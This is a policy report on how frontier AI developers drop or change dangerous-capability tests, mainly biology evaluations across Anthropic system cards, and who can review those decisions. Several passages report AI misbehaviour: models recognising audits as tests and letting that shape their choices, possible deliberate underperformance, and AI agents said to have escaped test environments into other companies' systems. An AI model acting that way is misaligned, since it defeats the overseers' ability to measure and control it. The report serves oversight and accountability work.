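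STREAM would not detect a dropped test. Its checklist does not cover which tests the developer ran on its previous model, and a test missing from a report gets no grade. Dropping a badly documented test could make a report look better, because the remaining tests would meet a larger share of the criteria. Reed and colleagues also chose only one report per company, so their study includes no earlier release for comparison.

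Two of the criteria would still make a missing test easier to interpret. Developers meet one by stating what result would rule a capability in or out, and the other by predicting near-term performance. In the invented example, suppose the developer had predicted in Model 2's card that the next model would pass the virology test. A reader who later found the test gone would at least know that the developer had expected that the test would no longer rule out the capability.

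STREAM is better at catching a change within a test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) when asked to pick one correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. If a developer switched formats between releases without saying so, readers could mistake a fall from 59% to 44% for a loss of ability.

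The first version of STREAM also leaves out studies with human participants, including uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Three of the ten tests on the July list for Claude Opus 4 are uplift trials or red teaming.

### Reviewers who compare a card with earlier ones

Other trackers assess the tests less directly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers' frameworks, which can stay the same when a developer replaces its biology tests. A website that Zach Stein-Perlman announced on LessWrong in 2025 examines whether companies' published test results support their safety claims. That comparison could reveal a dropped test indirectly if the remaining results no longer supported the claim.

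The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, came closer to the comparison needed to detect dropped tests. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

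The centre also found that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, though less than it had in the past. An index that only ranks companies would have recorded Anthropic's lead but missed its decline. Removing a disclosure is different from removing a test, but comparing a company's successive cards would catch both.

Individual commentators do some of this work from memory. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, opened a review of the November 2026 card by saying it would focus on what was new. This is a sensible way to read a long document, and the review picked up the renaming of one of Anthropic's cyber tests. But a reviewer looking for new text can easily overlook a missing test.

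### Ten biology tests, one year later

Anthropic's chemical and biological tests are a good case for checking what outsiders can find, because the company names its tests and the July 2025 sheet provides a starting list. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model at its release in May 2025, and Claude Mythos 5 was its most capable in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5.1 followed in September. The table matches the tests by name.

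| Test listed for Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | Kept | Kept |
| Multimodal virology (VCT) | Kept | Kept, in an updated version |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | Kept | Kept, but Anthropic plans to drop it and gives a reason |
| Expert red-teaming (Deloitte) | Kept | Renamed "expert and non-expert red teaming", without Deloitte's name |
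| ASL-4 expert red-teaming | Renamed, as part of "expert red teaming" | Renamed, as part of "expert and non-expert red teaming" |
| Bioweapons acquisition uplift trial | Replaced by a trial on catastrophic biological scenarios | Unclear |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Missing | Missing |
| LAB-Bench subset | Missing | Missing |
| Creative biology | Missing | Missing |
| Short-horizon computational biology | Missing | Missing |

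For June, four tests were kept, one was renamed, one was replaced and four were missing. For September, three were kept, two were renamed, one was unclear and four were missing. An automated check that matched only names would have flagged six of the ten tests in June, and two of those flags would have been false alarms or close to it.

It is not yet clear whether Anthropic gave reasons for dropping the four missing tests. It does not mention them in its June list of what it measured or in the chemical and biological section of the September card, but it could have explained the removals in the card for any model it introduced between Opus 4 and Mythos 5. The November 2025 sheet narrows the search. It still listed the LAB-Bench subset, creative biology and the computational biology tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic removed them later. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and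 Opus 4.8 all came between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Until someone has searched those cards, the number of tests dropped without a stated reason could be anything from zero to four.

The search takes work. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by a software company, lists the June card alone at 319 pages. Anthropic could spare readers the search with one sentence per test, repeated in each card or linked from it.

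Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much evidence was lost when Anthropic dropped its private set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions. Reed and colleagues had already singled out the set in 2025 because Anthropic gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, and they still cannot tell which of those skills the later cards no longer measure.

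In its November sheet, the Future of Life Institute grouped two of the other missing tests, creative biology and the computational biology tasks, under Anthropic's higher threshold, which then concerned advanced or state-scale biological research. The closest threshold in 2026 is the one for novel weapons, and whether Anthropic's models have crossed it is still an open question. Anthropic argues that they have not, and one of its main reasons is that Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideation. Judging by its name, the creative biology test seems relevant to that weakness, and a high score on it would count against Anthropic's argument.

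The newer tests for this threshold, however, are at least as demanding. In one, a model analyses a set of RNA sequences with measured properties and then designs better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, gave the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of them at both prediction and design. Another test asks the model to predict which of 1,000 altered viral shells will assemble correctly. The data for both tests are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The older computational tasks were "short-horizon", while Anthropic calls the RNA task "medium-horizon". These labels suggest, but do not prove, that harder tasks replaced easier ones.

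### One retirement announced and one study unaccounted for

In the September card, Anthropic gave clear notice that it intended to drop one of the ten tests, DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, from future cards. In this test, a model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and tries to get them past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic reported the results one more time for completeness.

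Its reason was that a good score no longer seemed a meaningful sign that the designs would work biologically. The automatic grading could reject approaches that might be valid and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus, so nobody can say whether the old scores were too high or too low. Mythos 5 had succeeded for 2 of 10 viruses and Mythos 5.1 for 1 of 10, both far below the level that Anthropic would have found even mildly concerning.

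Anthropic named the test, identified a specific fault in it and published final scores, but did not name a replacement. As with OpenAI's two retired biology tests, the model was doing badly on the test and the results were reassuring. A comparison that stops in September can include only the plan, so a tracker would have to check later cards to see whether Anthropic carried it out.

The uplift trial is harder to classify. The 2025 trial concerned how people acquire biological weapons. In the trial in the June 2026 card, five teams of three were given the model and asked to construct scenarios for a catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic listed this trial as evidence about novel weapons. It replaced the earlier trial in the sense that both measure how much a model helps people, but the tasks were different.

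This trial is missing from the table of tests in the September card. Anthropic still mentions "uplift trials" in its methods and conclusions, but it reports no results from one. It may have run a trial and combined the findings with those from red teaming, or it may have skipped the trial and kept some wording from the June card. Anthropic says it may omit such studies for models that do not advance the frontier, and it describes Mythos 5.1 as only modestly more capable in this area than Mythos 5. But it does not say that it used this exception, and elsewhere in the card it places the model at the frontier. Anthropic could have resolved this with a sentence stating whether the trial took place.

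### Missing names that are not dropped tests

Comparing models of different tiers produces the most false alarms. The November 2025 sheet lists six of the ten tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet is a less capable line than Opus, but a reader who compared this sheet with the July one would think that Anthropic had dropped four tests within months. Three of the four were the uplift trial and the two red-teaming exercises, which take experts a lot of time. The June 2026 tests for Mythos 5 included red teaming again, along with the new uplift trial, but not the fourth missing test, the knowledge questions.

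A tracker should compare each model with the last one of the same tier, or with the last one that advanced the developer's frontier. Release dates alone are a poor guide, because developers release models of several tiers within weeks of each other. Anthropic published cards for both Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and stated in the Sonnet 5 card that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

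Changes in a developer's terminology also cause false alarms. "ASL-4 expert red-teaming" was named after one of Anthropic's safety levels. By 2026, Anthropic sorted these tests by whether they concerned known or novel weapons, so the old name no longer fit. The June card has a single entry for expert red teaming that covers both. Counting this as a lost test would be wrong, though the experts may not still attempt everything they did in 2025.

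Results can also move from a card to a risk report. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out between the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so a tracker comparing the two cards would need to search that report too before recording a result as removed.

### Unchanged names that hide a change

The opposite error is to assume that a test hasn't changed because its name hasn't. Anthropic's version of the VCT shows how much this can matter. For the September card, Anthropic changed how it runs the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. It disclosed the change and gave scores from both versions for two older models.

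| Model | Earlier version of the VCT | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

The two older models swap places. On the same version of the test, the score fell slightly, from 0.59 for Mythos 5 to 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. A tracker that took 0.56 for Mythos 5 from the June card and 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 from the September card would instead report a small gain.

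None of these differences is large enough to tell two models apart with confidence. SecureBio's published version of the test has 322 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.9 percentage points, if the models' errors are independent. Two models would have to differ by nearly 8 points, and the largest gap in the table is 4. Anthropic also concluded that the deviations were not meaningful. Readers can check that conclusion because Anthropic published both sets of scores, which amounts to an overlap run.

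Anthropic explained its update to the VCT but not a change to the DNA test. In June, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one virus. In September, it had to meet all five grading criteria for all ten viruses on every method, which is far harder. The September wording may be a correction, because the June wording let a model reach high concern through a single virus without reaching low concern, which required success on all ten. A tracker that recorded only the test's name and the verdict "below the concern level" would have missed the change.

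The content of an exercise can also change. In June, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in language models and asked them to design crops that would resist an engineered plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The exercise in the November card, which Mowshowitz quotes, used scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth metals. The graders' estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 15 days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing the 15 days with June's 72.5 would wrongly suggest that the model had become much less useful.

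Results from small exercises can also differ by chance. In June, two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease beat all three specialist teams. In September, with the same scenario and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without it would take the top two places in a single ranking of six teams 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). So the reversal is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 helped non-specialists less than Mythos 5 did.

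The style of a model's answers can also move a score across a threshold. On one of the long-form virology tasks, which had a threshold of 0.80, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the dip to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading scheme gave credit for, not to a real loss of ability. That is plausible, since Mythos 5 was more capable in most other respects and scored 0.91 on the second task. If Anthropic had dropped the test right after the June card, the last published score on the first task would have been below the threshold for a reason that had little to do with how dangerous the model was.

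Scores on an identical test can become less comparable if newer models treat the test differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines figures from the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of the effect. These audits are separate from the biology tests, but they suggest that a tracker can confirm the questions stayed the same in any series of scores and still not know whether the models approached them in the same way.

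### Cards that change after release

System cards can change after publication. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day, in part to remove a quotation that came from a different model. Anthropic revised the Mythos 5 card on 11 June. Most of those changes were small, but one updated the description of a safeguard whose behaviour Anthropic had changed. Anthropic made further corrections on 25 June.

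Scores can also change after publication. While preparing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic discovered that errors in its testing tools had affected some results for Claude Opus 4.8. It published revised scores in the new card and described the differences as very minor. Anyone who had copied the original scores into a database would have to read the Mythos 5 card to learn that they needed replacing.

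Anthropic lists its edits to each card in a changelog at the front, so readers can see roughly what changed. But like the changelogs under the EU Code, these do not record when Anthropic leaves a test out of the next card.

Archives of old cards help only if they keep dated copies. Bike4Mind began keeping the Mythos 5 card after a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to the model on 12 June 2026. Its page summarizes the card and links to Anthropic's website, but Bike4Mind stores its copy privately because the file is large, and advises readers to fetch a fresh one from Anthropic. A fresh copy would include all later corrections, so readers could not use it to see the card as it was on the day of release. A text copy of Anthropic's card on GitHub, made between the revisions of 11 and 25 June, is more useful because readers can compare it line by line with the current version.

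## Who can review the decision to drop a test?

Several groups can look into a developer's decision to drop a test, but none of the arrangements they work under expressly covers retired tests. The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. It can demand the developer's records and test the model itself, though it usually acts after release and has to know what to ask. Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to notice the decision as it happens, but they can only report it. Other reviewers depend on what the developer gives them or publishes, so they can easily miss a dropped test.

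### The developer's own approvers

The developer's own staff are best placed to question the decision, but they have the least freedom to tell anyone outside the company. They can read every score and transcript, including those from interim versions of a model, and can object before the company commits to dropping the test.

Companies that have signed the EU Code must assign responsibility for managing risk at every level. Measure 8.1 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes one arrangement that satisfies this duty. In this arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how well the company manages those risks and must not also run research or product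 development. This separation is useful when a company is deciding whether to drop a test, because the team building a model has the most to gain from dropping a test that could delay the model's release.

But the measure doesn't require any of these people to approve a change in tests. A chief risk officer might sign off on removing a virology test, or might first learn of it from the finished Model Report. The reviews that OpenAI now holds before each release could catch a missing test if the reviewers compare the new model's evidence with the previous model's.

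An employee who disagrees with the decision can go to the regulator. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Dropping a test does not in itself violate the AI Act, so the employee would have to connect it to a violation, such as a failure to assess the model's risks properly.

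### What the AI Office can demand

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the powers it gained on that date. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

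Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit also applies to developers that ignore an information request, as the legal news site Mondaq reports, although Christoph gives their limit as 1%.

If the AI Office suspected that a developer had dropped an important test, it would probably start by requesting documents, such as the record of the decision, the last scores, and any results for the new model that the developer had left out. It can also request information needed to show compliance, so it could ask for the reasons in writing even if nobody had recorded them at the time. A misleading answer could lead to a fine.

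In the invented example, the AI Office could get the missing score by running the old virology test on Model 5. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators asked. To repeat a private test, the AI Office would first have to get the questions from the developer.

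None of these powers requires a developer to seek permission before it retires a test. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report around the time of release, when the developer has already chosen its tests. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, which a missing test alone would rarely establish.

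The public might not hear about any of this, because the European Commission must protect business secrets and other confidential information that it obtains in formal proceedings, although, as Mondaq notes, it may publicise some enforcement measures. Much supervision is also informal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve. A developer may already have explained a dropped test in one of these dialogues without outsiders knowing.

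Staffing also limits what the AI Office can review. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Comparing successive Model Reports test by test is slow, and a small team may not do it unless someone points out a problem.

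### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

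Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reports. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

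The safety questions covered outside evaluators' access to models, developers' responses to the evaluators' recommendations, monitoring of models after release, and protection of models from theft. Public accounts describe no other topics and don't mention retired tests. A developer's answer about recommendations could still reveal a disputed retirement. For example, if a developer dropped its virology test against an evaluator's advice, a full answer would include the disagreement. But the developer would have no recommendation to report if it had never told its evaluators about the change.

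The companies had replied by early November, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

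That is a discouraging sign for oversight of retired tests. Developers are explicitly required to report serious incidents, and the incidents attract publicity. If the AI Office has trouble tracking even those, it is unlikely to notice on its own that a set of biology questions has disappeared from a Model Report.

### What the AI Office has said about changing tests

The AI Office could tell developers what it expects when they replace or drop a test, but it does not appear to have done so publicly. When its taskforce of signatories discussed monitoring released models in July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on real use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

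A developer might cite usage data when it drops a test, but this data would be a poor substitute for a rule-out test because it shows only what people have tried to do with a model so far.

The AI Office has paid more attention to who does the testing. On 15 July, experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. An independent evaluator is more likely to object to retiring a test when doing so suits the developer, but the proposal as described there does not cover the developer's choice of tests. Virkkunen told TVN24 and other media that the August requests came with guidance on how outside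 evaluation should work. That guidance may be more specific.

### External evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a risk on which the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". It may also go ahead without them if it cannot find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

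This part of the Code comes closest to covering retired tests where it gives evaluators rights to information. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, evaluators should receive test sets and past evaluation results "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. An evaluator testing the invented Model 5 for biological risk could reasonably ask for the earlier virology scores, and then ask why Model 5 had none. The evaluator could rerun the test if given the old questions and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But the developer could reply that virology results are not "appropriate" for someone hired to run a protocol-planning task. In practice, outside evaluators have usually had limited access, information and time.

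Under the Code, external evaluators test the model but have no power to stop a release. If a test is dropped, they can object in their report. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from external evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and Measure 7.2 requires it to describe whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead. A written objection should therefore normally reach the AI Office.

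An evaluator's complaint might not reach the public. The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, but only as far as their confidentiality obligations permit, so a developer with a strict contract could keep the complaint private. The developer also chooses its evaluators, though it must explain the choice to the AI Office.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The state's requirement to have a framework starts the same year, so auditors can judge what a developer did against its framework.

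Compliance audits, like the laws' rules on justifying changes, help with retired tests mainly if the framework names those tests. An auditor should notice if the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but may never learn that the developer dropped a test the framework didn't mention.

A yearly audit will also come late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an auditor could be examining evidence for a model the company had already replaced. But an auditor who looks at a year's releases together is more likely to notice a test that appears in the first release but not the last.

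### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026 and compared them to examiners stationed inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

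In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Someone with an employee's access could learn that a team plans to drop a test and ask why before the new system card comes out. They could also look at results that never appear in a system card, such as interim models' scores on the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired.

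The announced terms do not mention retired tests, so it is less certain that anyone would review the decision to drop one. OpenAI's four assessors are known mainly for studying autonomous or deceptive behaviour and the inner workings of models, not for biology. Unless one assessor's scope includes biological risk, all four could miss the removal of a virology test. METR's staff at Anthropic would be better placed to examine what happened to the company's tests of automated AI research, since METR specialises in that area and Anthropic publicly described the saturated tests only as a group.

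The redaction rights should not usually prevent an evaluator from reporting a retirement, since a test's name and the reason for dropping it are seldom sensitive. A delay could do more harm, because if OpenAI asked for two months before publication, its next model might be out before anyone learned that evidence for the current one was missing.

The AI Office will discuss embedded evaluation at a workshop in January 2027. It has asked whether evaluators should be free to publish what access a developer refused them, how long a developer may delay a report, and whether reports should indicate if redacted material affects their conclusions. Its list of information that evaluators might receive includes advance notice of new training methods. The European Commission does not mention advance notice of retired tests, which would also fit there. The list is only illustrative, so participants could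 propose adding it.

An evaluator that works closely with AI developers may be less eligible to help the regulator. Before the European Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore count against METR, even though few outsiders will know as much about how those companies choose their tests.

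### Reviewers who work from published documents

Anyone can criticise a system card in public, but the developer does not have to answer. In September 2026, a group called MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not, but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

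MCNAIR objected that the conclusion relied too heavily on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red teaming, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also worried that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated tests for this threshold since 28 May 2026, when the RNA design task appeared in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. Exercises that need a lot of expert time may become impractical as models improve.

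MCNAIR also suspected that the RNA task underestimated the model. Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens (units of text), which MCNAIR priced at $50. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the wages MCNAIR assumed. MCNAIR estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. Equal spending is a debatable standard, since a model may need far less money than a person to do the same work. But MCNAIR also suggested showing how the score changes with a larger budget, which would reveal whether the task underestimated the model even if equal spending is the wrong standard.

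MCNAIR's strongest concern was the lack of outside review. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks, including autonomy, but disclosed no similar assessment of chemical and biological risks. Because Anthropic relied so much on subjective evidence, MCNAIR wanted someone independent to check the main claims.

These criticisms all concern tests that Anthropic reported or reviews it could have commissioned. MCNAIR did not discuss the company's plan, announced in the same card, to drop its DNA screening test, although losing an automated test would have supported MCNAIR's argument. It also did not mention the four biology tests that had disappeared since Claude Opus 4, whose absence readers could have noticed only by comparing the card with older documents.

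SecureBio could go further in its review of a recent Anthropic risk report because it drew on non-public information. MCNAIR recommended similar reviews for major releases. It argued that an assessor should at least see all the non-public data used in the risk decision, get answers to follow-up questions and be able to state its conclusions publicly.

Even that standard could miss a retired test. Once a developer stops using a test, its results may no longer be among the data "used" in the decision, so an assessor could receive everything promised without seeing those results. Follow-up questions help only if the assessor knows the test existed. SecureBio would probably notice if a major virology test were missing. But if the missing test were its own Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio would be judging the retirement of its own work, and a different reviewer would be better.

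### How the reviewers compare

| Reviewer | What can it see? | When? | Can it object? | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own approvers | All scores, transcripts and internal reasons | Before the decision, if the company involves them | Yes, and senior ones can block it | Only with the company's permission |
| AI Office | Documents it requests, and the model itself if it orders an evaluation | Usually after release | Yes, with orders and fines if the developer breaks the law | Some enforcement measures, but not confidential material |
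| External evaluators under the Code | The model, and past results "as appropriate" | Usually before release | In their reports, without a veto | Yes, within their confidentiality obligations |
| Illinois auditors | What the developer must show them for the audit | Once a year from 2028 | In their findings | Depends on the rules for audit reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | During its time inside the company | In its reports | Yes, subject to narrow redactions |
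| OpenAI's four assessors | What their agreed scope covers | During their time inside the company | In their reports | Yes, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| SecureBio, for an Anthropic risk report | Public documents and some non-public information | When it carries out a review | In its review | Yes, it published its review |
| MCNAIR and other outside readers | Public documents | After publication | Yes, but the developer need not answer | Yes |

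## What should an explanation of a dropped test contain?

An explanation of a dropped test should let readers work out what the old results still show and what the developer's safety conclusion now depends on. It needs nine fields, each of which prevents a particular mistake. A developer that has kept the right records can write the explanation in under 200 words.

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
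|---|---|
| The test's name and version | Taking a renamed test for a dropped one, or overlooking a change to a test that kept its name |
| The harm scenario it served | Accepting a replacement that measures something else |
| The last scores, and how the developer elicited them | Assuming that models were still failing the test when it disappeared |
| The reason, with evidence | Trusting old scores from a faulty test, or distrusting sound ones |
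| The replacement and its line | Finding a low score reassuring without knowing what would count as a high one |
| An overlap run | Reading a difference between two tests as a difference between two models |
| What now carries the conclusion | Assuming that the new test supports the conclusion, when safeguards or staff judgement do |
| Who approved the change, and when | Missing that the developer changed the test after seeing a bad score |
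| Whether the developer will rerun the old test | Missing a later fall in scores, which could mean that a model is holding back |

The test's version matters because developers often adapt public tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI once turned the multiple-choice questions of the ProtocolQA benchmark into open-ended ones. A ProtocolQA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

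The approval date is useful only alongside the date of the first results. If the developer in the invented example chose its new task in March and first ran Model 5 on it in April, it could not have based the choice on the model's score, unless it had tried interim versions of the model earlier.

The explanation can identify the approver by role instead of by name. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories of the EU Code must describe in their frameworks how they have assigned responsibility for risk. The AI Office could therefore look up the role in the framework to see whether the approver is independent of the team that built the model.

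A worn-out test can still be worth rerunning, because an automated question set costs little to run and can warn of a problem. If a future Model 6 scored 60% on virology questions where Model 4 scored 90%, the developer should suspect refusals, a broken test setup or deliberate underperformance, since the model probably wouldn't have lost the knowledge. OpenAI used Monorepo-Bench similarly when it studied sandbagging.

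The full nine-field explanation is for tests that once helped to rule out a danger, or that would have triggered safeguards if a model had passed. A single line would do for a test that never supported a safety conclusion, since filling in nine fields for every one of a developer's forty automated question sets would be excessive.

### What published proposals ask for

The closest published template is the deprecation report that San Joaquin and colleagues designed for benchmarks. It identifies the version and the affected parts, justifies the decision, gives a timeline, suggests alternatives and explains what to do with old results. It also names the issuing body and gives a contact address.

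San Joaquin and colleagues filled in two samples for a coding benchmark, SWE-bench, using real flaws and invented dates. In one, they advise readers to stop using the old results for comparisons. In the other, for a smaller version of the benchmark, they advise readers to remove the faulty tasks and reassess the old results. A developer that withdraws a flawed virology test should likewise state which of these it advises, because readers may be able to salvage the earlier scores.

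They also suggest that the AI Office keep a list of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers selling models in the EU would have to update their model cards after a notice, and a benchmark's creators could appeal. The list would help readers check a developer's claim that a public test is flawed. It would help less with private tests, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the questions.

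This design draws on an earlier framework for withdrawing datasets. According to *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), that framework also covers who may use the data after withdrawal, usually for research, legal or historical purposes. Developers need to decide who may use a retired test too, since nobody can rerun it if the developer has deleted its questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a much lighter option, a voluntary label for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded.

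Other proposals start from the regulator's needs. In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI published nine recommendations on biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes part of the problem to differences in methods, human baselines and reporting formats, which make developers' evaluations hard to compare. It identifies five priorities:

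- evaluating the risks of "trusted access" programmes, which give selected users a model on different terms from the public
- setting up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents
- reporting how well safeguards work against biological misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks

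Two of the five affect what an explanation should contain, although none is about retired tests. If each threshold has a named response, a developer that drops a test because a model has crossed the threshold can state exactly which safeguards follow. Trusted access complicates that statement because a developer might reasonably stop measuring virology knowledge in a public model with strong filters, yet still need the results for a version it gives to laboratories with some filters removed. The explanation should therefore state which versions of the model its conclusion covers.

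In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers present many judgement calls as technical matters. One example is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes on capability tests. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but more likely to credit the model with one it lacks. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical choice.

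As a remedy, Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the steps in a model's life where developers must make such choices, including when to stop testing. Developers would record their decisions in it, along with the principles behind them. The AI Office could then compare companies and identify consistent outliers.

Retiring a test would fit well in such a taxonomy because the decision is only partly technical. Statistics can show that a test no longer separates two models, but not that the developer may stop looking for the danger. Martino Lena deliberately leaves open what a justification should look like, however, so a developer might enter "retired, saturated" in the right place and add very little. The AI Office would know from the taxonomy where to find the justification, but it would still need something like the nine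 fields to know what to expect there.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording a "defeater", a reason to doubt part of a safety argument. The card records the affected claim or piece of evidence, why the doubt matters, the reviewers' expertise, the date and any remaining risk. A developer that finds a fault in a test could fill in a card and base its public explanation on it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a co-operative pilot assessment of several companies, concluded that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. METR also acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

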